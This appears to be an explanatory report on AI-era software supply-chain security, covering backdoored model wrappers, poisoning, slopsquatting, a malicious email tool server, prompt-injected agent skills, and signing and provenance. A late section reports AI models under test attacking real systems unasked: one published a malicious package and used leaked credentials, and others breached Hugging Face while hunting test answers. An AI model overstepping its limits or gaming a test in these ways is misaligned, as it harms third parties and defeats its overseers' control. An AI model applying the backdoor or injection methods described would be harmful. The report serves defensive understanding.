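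The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file holds two short codes. One is a hash of the wrapper, and the other is made by combining the marker with a secret key. When the program runs, the wrapper recalculates both codes and changes the model's answer only if both match. Someone who inspects only the settings file sees two meaningless strings, and any real change to the wrapper's code disables the attack. The attack worked with fifteen text and image models, including some that the researchers could reach only through an online service.

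This design requires someone to supply the secret key on the computer where the application runs, because the key isn't in the published files. An attacker who can do that already has some influence over the victim's system. A careful reader could also notice the code in the wrapper for changing answers. If the shop has a trusted copy of the wrapper, it could detect the alteration by comparing hashes, but that wouldn't help if the original publisher were the attacker.

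### Has this happened outside laboratories?

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US published advice on AI supply chains. A short case study in the advice states that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data" and that several organisations have been victims.

The guidance cites "joint reporting" on AI data security for the first statement and other research from 2025 for the second. It doesn't name an attacker, victim, dataset or affected model, or describe how anyone confirmed the poisoning. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but readers can't judge it from this document.

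The guidance also uses "poisoning" broadly, including both malicious changes that make a model less accurate and text that a model later mistakes for an instruction. The statement could therefore be true even though Semgrep found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model.

The best-documented case of interference with training still involves an intern, whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024. Because the intern was an insider, the case doesn't show that outsiders can poison a model through the web. Gao's team also noted that earlier real attacks on machine learning frameworks had targeted the computers running them, for example to steal data, rather than the models' behaviour.

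Backdoors may have escaped the available tests, but attackers may also have little reason to use them yet. The people who compromised LiteLLM could collect valuable keys within hours, while someone who poisons training data has to wait months for a model that may never learn the backdoor. Attacking a model through a compromised package is closer to what these attackers already do, because anyone who can publish a malicious version of a package that many AI applications load already has the access that Gao's method requires.

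## What happens when flaws are found faster than they are fixed?

An honest mistake in a component can let attackers in just as well as malicious code they planted. AI models have become very good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Confirming a flaw, fixing it and getting the fix to users still depend largely on people.

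### From discovery to update

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open source project normally reports it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, then write and test a fix. They release the fix in a new version with a public notice, and the flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Until the release, everyone involved is supposed to keep the details secret, which is called an embargo.

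The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers that a vulnerability report is not a breach but "a head start". The head start ends when the fix is released, because anyone can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Users who haven't updated are then in more danger than before, and some can't update until a hosting company, a Linux distribution or another package adopts the fix. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

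Delays also build up before the fix, especially in a project with one or two unpaid maintainers. Suppose a volunteer can deal with four reports a week, and AI tools raise the number arriving from three a week to ten. The backlog then grows by six a week, so after ten weeks 60 reports are waiting. A new report will wait 60 ÷ 4 = 15 weeks, or 105 days, for attention. That is longer than the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before publishing the details, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

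Reports that turn out to be wrong take up time too. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October while also working through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a total of 93,450 CVEs on 9 November, so either more than 6,500 were added in about a week or the two totals count slightly different things.

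These totals count flaws by the year they were found, so a mistake that a programmer made in 2010 and a researcher found in 2026 adds one to the 2026 figure. The rise therefore doesn't show that software has become worse. The totals also count a trivial flaw in an obscure program the same as a critical one in PHP.

Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the year's vulnerabilities. That share has barely changed, but the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so the number of known exploited flaws has roughly doubled as well, to about 1,400. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and others will come later.

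### What Anthropic's ledger counts

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. For flaws in open source projects, Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings and a dashboard with a running total. Each ledger entry begins as a hash of the finding's details, so that when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match.

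*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck sorted the entries as they stood on 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, the ledger marks 4.3% as fixed. VulnCheck's figure is lower, at 0.6%, because it compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings. Most of those are candidates that maintainers had not been told about and so could not have fixed.

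Even 4.3% is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12.4%, as patched. This count includes any fix that maintainers released after receiving a report, whether or not they replied. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats the 217 "fixed" flaws as a subset of the 629. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", so the reason for the gap between the two counts is unclear.

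The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Over about the same two months, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers were still fixing flaws.

Fixes were still falling behind reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches.

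| Date | Reported | Patched | Share patched | Reported but not patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, while the number without one tripled to 4,458. Not all of these need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers still have to read those reports to find out which are false.

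Neither the ledger nor the dashboard shows how many users have installed the fixes, or what Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, find and repair in their own products. Anthropic also cannot take credit for every patch. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which a company called AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVEs and knows of attacks on two of them. At the general rate of 1.4%, about six would have been attacked. These flaws may have been less useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, but many are too recent to judge.

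### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP. In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab carried out the language's first external audit in years, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. A tight budget limited how much of the code the auditors could examine, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of the flaws they reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of another.

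PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. Researchers eventually showed that an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. On one common setup, the Apache web server with PHP built in, the attack worked with default settings and before any of the website's own code ran, so careful programming by the site's owner would not have prevented it.

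In 2024, nobody knew how to exploit the fault. The security team found several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash a server or forcing changes on many outside developers. The team made decisions by consensus and was afraid of choosing badly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

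AI-assisted audits ended the uncertainty in less than two weeks. The security company Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server through the memory fault, and OpenAI separately reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz found another way to exploit the fault on 24 August. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority and eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. They also fixed a second critical flaw, in which an error could leave PHP using memory from an earlier visitor's request.

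They planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October, but the two CVE numbers began to circulate online on Tuesday 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, traces the leak to several people, including one who wrote an anonymous forum post that was removed after screenshots had spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. According to Daubois, the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the practical details. People spreading them recommended a settings change as the fix and never mentioned the temporary measure that would have helped.

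PHP brought the release forward to 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

At least one attacker may have known about the flaws before the public leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches and three days before the leak. Somebody had either broken the embargo privately or found the flaws independently.

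Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that "mass activity" followed soon after the release. Most attempts seem to have failed, which would explain why nobody had reported mass exploitation by 26 October. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote at about that time that attacks had succeeded against honeypots (decoy servers), but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. As far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Calif and another auditor, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but had not released them. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that website owners had largely escaped mass hacking.

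The repairs continued for another month. Details of another flaw became public two days after the October patches, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) gave 19 November as the expected date for the fix. Attackers therefore had almost four weeks to study the flaw before users could install an official patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists a gap in the October repair among the seven critical flaws addressed that day. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that an attacker could trigger when something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a visitor's session data.

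By December, Irei was asking whether the security world had overreacted. The lack of known breaches doesn't settle the question. The flaws were hard to exploit, which would have limited the damage anyway, but many owners also patched or closed their sites within hours. Other owners could not easily do either. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Sanabria points out that old routers and storage devices also contain PHP, though he considers these low-risk unless outsiders can reach them.

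### Thirty-six hours to update an AI gateway

AI tools contain ordinary coding mistakes too. In April 2026, soon after attackers had planted code in two LiteLLM releases, a flaw involving the LiteLLM gateway's database became public. Attackers were exploiting it within about 36 hours. An attacker who gets into that database can steal the AI keys of the company using the gateway without publishing a malicious release.

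This makes the advice to wait before installing new versions harder to follow. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October, but it would have used up two-thirds of the time available in April. The online shop with the chatbot would need someone to read security notices every day, including weekends, and decide which updates could not wait.

Besides theft, companies risk losing their models. In July 2026 an attack known as Jadepuffer destroyed a trained model. A company can revoke a stolen key and reinstall a damaged package, but if it loses the only copy of a model, it must pay to train it again, and the new model may behave slightly differently. The shop could protect its fine-tuned chatbot cheaply by keeping a backup that nobody can delete through the server that runs the chatbot.

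### Too many reports, or safer code?

Garrity thinks Glasswing is "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". His best evidence comes from curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

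Anthropic's own figures look much better. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But those were only about 17% of the total, and the rate counts a flaw as valid even if it duplicates a known one or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched on 8 October that leaves the checking to maintainers who sign up. By then, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic later lowered its totals because many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

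Inflated severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to VulnCheck figures that Cornelißen cites. A volunteer who trusts an inflated rating will drop other work for a problem that could have waited.

There is also evidence that AI makes code safer. PHP's developers had known about the memory fault for two years without fixing it, and started full-time work on it only when Calif and OpenAI showed how dangerous it was. The attack attempt of 17 October suggests that the flaw would not have stayed secret much longer even if it had gone unreported. Not all maintainers resent the reports, either. In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a PHP Foundation engineer who sent AI-generated findings to other PHP projects describes only one negative response.

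That engineer focused on showing how to reproduce each problem, which spares the maintainer much of the checking. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that also verifies its findings before sending them, and he says projects have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. Both he and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, have an interest in the comparison. Still, the results suggest that maintainers cope much better with a few verified reports than with thousands of unverified ones.

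Maintainers also need time to write the fixes, and for most projects nobody pays for it. The PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the October flaws. It had hired staff for security work only months before. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for more. Most open source projects have fewer than five maintainers and no foundation, so a report as serious as Calif's could reach someone who can only work on it in the evenings.

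## What changes when AI agents choose and install the components?

The AI models that find flaws in open source code also write new code and choose which components it will use. A coding agent writes code, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task.

Suppose one of the shop's developers asks an agent to let the chatbot read delivery dates from a courier's spreadsheets. The agent can search for a package that does this, but the model can also write a package name from memory, as it writes any other text. The agent then runs the installer, which fetches the package and its transitive dependencies and runs any installation scripts. If something fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again, perhaps with a different package. It often works under the developer's own account, so anything it installs can read the same tokens and passwords as the developer's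 other programs.

| Step | What a careful developer would do | What can happen with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Look up the package's page, age and maintainers | The agent uses a name that the model produced |
| Installing | Read the command before running it | The agent runs it at once, and may try several names |
| Granting access | Decide which tokens the task needs | The agent already has all the developer's tokens |
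| Reviewing | Notice a new line in the dependency list | The line arrives inside a large change that the agent wrote |

Many developers skipped these checks long before they had agents. An agent can make skipping them routine, and it can install far more packages in a day than a person would.

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command. This helps only if the person knows whether the package is the right one, and someone who approves dozens of commands a day may stop reading them. Natanzi and Tang list human approval as one of several defences, along with giving the agent only the access it needs and running its commands in an isolated environment. They point out that output that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can change a database. LiteLLM's coding agent had its owner's token, which gave it much more access than it needed.

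### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these names by asking models many programming questions, then register one on PyPI or npm and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tested the idea with a harmless package. He asked several models 2,500 programming questions, and their answers repeatedly included instructions to install "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face has a command-line tool of that name, but it comes in a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado registered his package under the incorrect name around the start of 2024. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and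 March 2024.

Neither figure measures how many people followed a model's advice. The second article notes that some downloads may have come from users' own mistakes or from bad advice on message boards. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Chinese company Alibaba had also included the invented name in the installation instructions for one of its projects, so people could install the package without asking a model.

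Spracklen and colleagues published a much larger study in 2025, which *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises and repeats with newer models. Spracklen's team generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. Most of these names (81%) came from only one model, but about 39,000 came from at least two, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of every model that produced it.

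In April 2026 Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models, and in November he checked the names against the live registries.

| Measure | Spracklen and colleagues, 2023–2024 models | Churilov, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models: share of package mentions that were invented | 5.2% on average, 3.59% for the best | 3.6% to 5.0% across four models |
| Open models: share of package mentions that were invented | 21.7% on average | 4.8% for the one model tested |
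| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python |

Open models appear to have improved greatly, but Churilov tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2, which is large and capable. He warns that smaller open models may still invent package names as often as the 2024 ones did. Commercial models have improved little, if at all. Churilov's new checks removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth. His earlier method, which relied on the package lists from Spracklen's study, gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The results don't cover the more capable models released since April.

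All five models invented the same 104 names. More than half were one character away from the name of a real package, so slopsquatting overlaps with the older trick of registering lookalike names. PyPI prohibits registering some of the names, and the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names.

Churilov also checked all 2,282 package names that the models invented. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One of those packages contained malware. Most of the others contained files that he did not inspect, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them.

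Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names public for those six months. The names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others, although the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a large effect. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. The attackers may have been hoping for typing mistakes rather than watching what models invent.

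A rough calculation puts the present danger in proportion. Depending on the model, between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. If 3% of answers contain one, and somebody has registered 1.1% of those names, the share of answers that lead to a newly registered package is

0.03 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00033, or about 1 in 3,000.

Many of those packages would be harmless. But the calculation assumes that an attacker is equally likely to choose any name, when attackers would choose the names that models repeat most often. The risk could therefore rise quickly even if the models stayed the same.

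The models Churilov tested answered each question without looking anything up. A coding agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error message and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no error, so this safeguard doesn't protect against the attack. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a defence that prevents a model from naming nonexistent packages as it writes. This defence has the same limit, because the attacker's package exists.

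A one-day wait for new releases is also weak protection here, because a slopsquatter can register a name months before anyone installs it. The shop would do better to give its agent a list of approved packages and have a developer check each addition. That takes a few minutes per package, and most small projects don't add many.

### A tool server that copied every email

An agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text. Many agents get them from tool servers, programs that offer actions such as sending an email or searching a database. Most tool servers use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server gives the model a written description of each action, which guides when and how the model calls it. An attacker can therefore put something harmful in either the server's code or its descriptions.

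The attacker behind postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark, put the malicious behaviour in the package's code. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly and that version 1.0.16 added a single line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The developer was impersonating Postmark, which confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September 2025 and also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

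The same line of code could have stolen email from an ordinary program, but with an agent there was less chance that anyone would notice. The tool added the extra recipient after the agent handed over the message, then returned a success result. If the shop had used postmark-mcp to answer customers, a stranger would have received their names, addresses and complaints, while every reply arrived as normal.

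Koi estimated that the package was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses, and they are probably too high. Paubox, an email company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total, so a single week with 1,500 would account for nearly all of them. One organisation can also download a package many times, and some downloads would have been of the harmless versions.

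The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' computers kept forwarding email. Users who had pinned their version at 1.0.15 or earlier were safe.

Other attackers have used tool servers only as bait. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the official tool server for Postgres, a widely used database. Its installation script ran automatically and sent out the computer's network name and other details, so this kind of attack can succeed before the agent uses the tool.

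### Skills: instructions as components

A skill is a folder of files that an agent uses to do a particular job, such as trading cryptocurrency or formatting a report. Its main part is a text file of instructions in ordinary language, and it may also include scripts. Users download skills from marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves a personal assistant called OpenClaw.

An agent treats the text of a skill as guidance on what to do next. An attacker can therefore write a skill that contains instructions to download and run a program. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Tools that scan program code for malware may miss these instructions, because a harmful sentence can look like any other.

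Snyk (2026) explains that an OpenClaw skill gets the same access as the agent, including the user's files, stored passwords and messaging accounts. It can also change the notes the agent keeps between sessions, so its effects may continue after the user deletes the skill. In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review.

That month, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, described Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills for nine kinds of problem. Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and a flaw it rated critical in 534 (13.4%).

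| Severity | What counted as a flaw | Share of ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Downloads from suspicious sources | 10.9% |
| Critical | Malicious code | 5.3% |
| Critical | Hidden or deceptive instructions | 2.6% |
| High | Careless handling of passwords and keys | 7.1% |
| High | Passwords or keys written into the skill | 0.7% |
| Medium | Use of outside content, such as web pages or forum posts | 17.7% |
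| Medium | Direct access to money | 8.7% |
| Medium | Changes to the computer's system services | 7.6% |
| Medium | Code or instructions fetched from elsewhere at run time | 2.9% |

The most common flaw is the use of outside content, which is often the whole purpose of the skill. A skill that summarises forum posts has to read them, and an attacker could post a message there that the agent mistakes for an instruction. This risk exists even if the skill's author has done nothing wrong. But the total of 1,467 skills mostly measures this kind of exposure, and 933 of them had no critical flaw.

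Snyk's announcement gives much higher figures than its technical report. The announcement's headline refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills, but the technical report gives 76 confirmed malicious skills and a prompt injection rate of 2.6%. The announcement also says that 10.9% of skills contain passwords or keys. The technical report counts 34 such skills, which is under 1%, so the 10.9% figure looks like a copying mistake.

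The 76 confirmed malicious skills are about one in 52, compared with roughly one model in 2,100 to 2,600 in the most recent counts on Hugging Face. The methods differ, and Snyk counted copies of the same malicious skill separately if they had different names or authors. One account had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check every flagged skill by hand, so there were probably more than 76. Even after a large correction, ClawHub would look much more dangerous than Hugging Face.

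All 76 skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can lead an agent to ignore warnings that would otherwise stop it from running the code. None of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, had a critical flaw. Popularity is still a poor guide to safety, since the team saw malicious skills with high download counts and warns that attackers can inflate those counts.

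A skill can also change after someone has reviewed it. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to check the site every few hours and download new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered this a serious weakness, because whoever controlled the site could have given new orders to the agents of 1.5 million users. A hash of the original skill would not have revealed any new instructions, because they came from the website.

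Marketplaces have since added scanners, but Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes tests in which malicious skills got past them. The shop's developers could read a short skill in full before installing it, which they couldn't do with most packages. They would also have to read any scripts it contains and refuse skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere.

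### When AI systems under test reached the real supply chain

In two cases in 2026, AI models attacked real systems in the supply chain during tests of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to.

In the first, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to Sophos, a security company, the model found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, and it created a malicious package with that name. Slopsquatters do the same with package names that models have invented.

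Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 published three versions of the package and that 15 real systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the package was online for about an hour and indicates that the leak came from a security company's scanner. Some of the other 14 systems may also have been scanners, since scanners download new packages automatically. The package was new, so nobody who installed an existing project received altered code.

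Anthropic at first thought Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a closer study, the company concluded that the model had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

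The second case was a breach of the model hub Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an AI agent whose origin the company did not yet know. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The models had been looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

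The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. According to a later timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they also got into the systems that hold the company's source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. They also read some records of customers' searches. Fortune (2026) names Modal Labs as another company whose systems OpenAI's agent reached.

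Nobody has reported that the models behind the breach altered any component that Hugging Face distributes. In its first statement, the company said it had verified that its own published packages and container images were clean, and that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models, datasets and applications on the hub. The later timeline that Schneier quotes went further, saying that the breach had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages apart from the five datasets. Checking all of the millions of models on the hub would be a very large job. But the models behind the breach were looking for test answers, and investigators had records of about 17,600 of their actions to examine.

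In response, OpenAI tightened the settings of its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It also shut down the prototype, restricted access to it and promised stronger protections and monitoring during tests. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Users who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could check whether the file on the hub had changed.

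## What can signatures and build records prove?

A hash recorded before the July breach would show a Hugging Face user that a file had changed, but not who changed it or whether the change did any harm. Signatures, public logs and build records provide some of that missing information. All three rely on hashes, because a hash can represent a whole file in a few dozen characters.

If the online shop downloads a package and its hash matches the one in the shop's own records, the file is the same one it used before. For a first download, the shop needs the correct hash from someone it trusts. A hash shown on the download page is weak protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

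A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the private key. Anyone checking a signature still has to find the right public key and trust that nobody has stolen the private one. PyPI used to accept these signatures but dropped them because few publishers used them and a large share couldn't be verified.

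A public log of signatures makes misuse easier to notice. Each signature adds a permanent entry, so a publisher who watches the log can spot a release it never made, although a thief can still sign a malicious file. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole log. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, and outsiders keep copies of it. This structure, called a Merkle tree, also keeps checks short. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

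A provenance attestation also records where the file came from. It lists the build service, the source repository and the instructions the service followed, along with the hash of the finished file.

| Check | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Is this exactly the expected file? | Who made it? |
| Signature | Did the holder of this key or identity approve it? | Was the holder a thief? |
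| Public log | Does everyone see the same signed release? | Is the publisher watching the log? |
| Provenance attestation | Which pipeline built it, and from which source? | Had anyone tampered with the source or the pipeline? |

### Keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore, an open source signing system, removes the need to store a private key. The signing process has five steps:

1. The developer's computer or build pipeline creates a new pair of keys.
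2. It proves its identity through a login service, such as Google's or GitHub's.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity, often for only ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the file's hash and enters the signature in Sigstore's public log.
5. It discards the private key.

A user then checks that the signature fits the file, that the certificate names the expected identity and that the log contains the entry. A thief can no longer steal a key and use it months later, but anyone who controls the identity can get a new certificate at any time. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code took the pipeline's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore (SLSA, 2026). The resulting build records correctly named TanStack's repository and release instructions.

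### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA grades build records by how hard they are to falsify. Build Level 1 requires only a record of how the package was built. At Level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that builds cannot affect one another and the code being built cannot access the signing key.

Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in build records reach only Level 2. A Level 3 build service would have stopped one build from planting files in another build's cache, which is how the attackers reached TanStack's release pipeline. Level 2 still helps against an impostor who publishes a package of the same name, because the impostor cannot produce a build record from the real repository.

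Level 3 moves trust from individual developers to the build platform. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared set of build instructions instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

A simpler check, an alarm for any release from a failed pipeline run, would also have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because the malware had broken some tests. SLSA notes that the usual tools for checking build records ignore whether a run failed.

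### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing applies the same short-lived identities to package registries. npm made it generally available in July 2025. According to GitHub (2025), which runs npm, maintainers enter the names of their organisation, repository, release instructions file and environment (a named group of settings in GitHub). When the pipeline tries to publish a release, it presents a signed statement of its identity, and npm accepts the release if the statement matches those details.

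The March attack on LiteLLM relied on the theft of a stored token. PyPI (2026) also blames token theft for malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package. A pipeline that uses trusted publishing has no such token to steal, provided its maintainers also delete the old ones.

Adoption is patchy. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* looked at the 27 most downloaded packages in May 2026, too few to show what smaller projects do. When a project uses trusted publishing, npm automatically adds a provenance attestation if the package and its source repository are both public, but maintainers can turn this off. Until September 2026, each package could have only one trusted pipeline, so some projects kept a long-lived token for test versions and other special releases, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Projects can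 now add more pipelines, but each one is another route an attacker could use.

The Red Hat attack of June 2026 exploited npm's settings, which specify a repository and a file name but no branch. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how the attacker used a maintainer's account to put counterfeit release instructions on temporary branches. The protections on the main branch stayed in place, but npm accepted the packages, and their build records were valid. A project can reduce this risk by naming an environment that GitHub allows only the main branch to use. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with a valid build record.

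Such cases support a dissenting view from the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many JavaScript projects. It thinks the most secure choice for many projects is to publish from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second login step, because a pipeline has more hidden parts that can go wrong. It recommends this mainly for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. But the Shai-Hulud worms stole tokens from maintainers' computers, so the advice holds only if malware cannot complete the second step by itself.

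### SlugFest: trusting a name that changed hands

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing, which it named SlugFest. npm recognised a trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent ID that GitHub gives it. If a maintainer abandoned the name but left npm's setting in place, a stranger could claim the name on GitHub and publish the package without stealing a password or token. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026).

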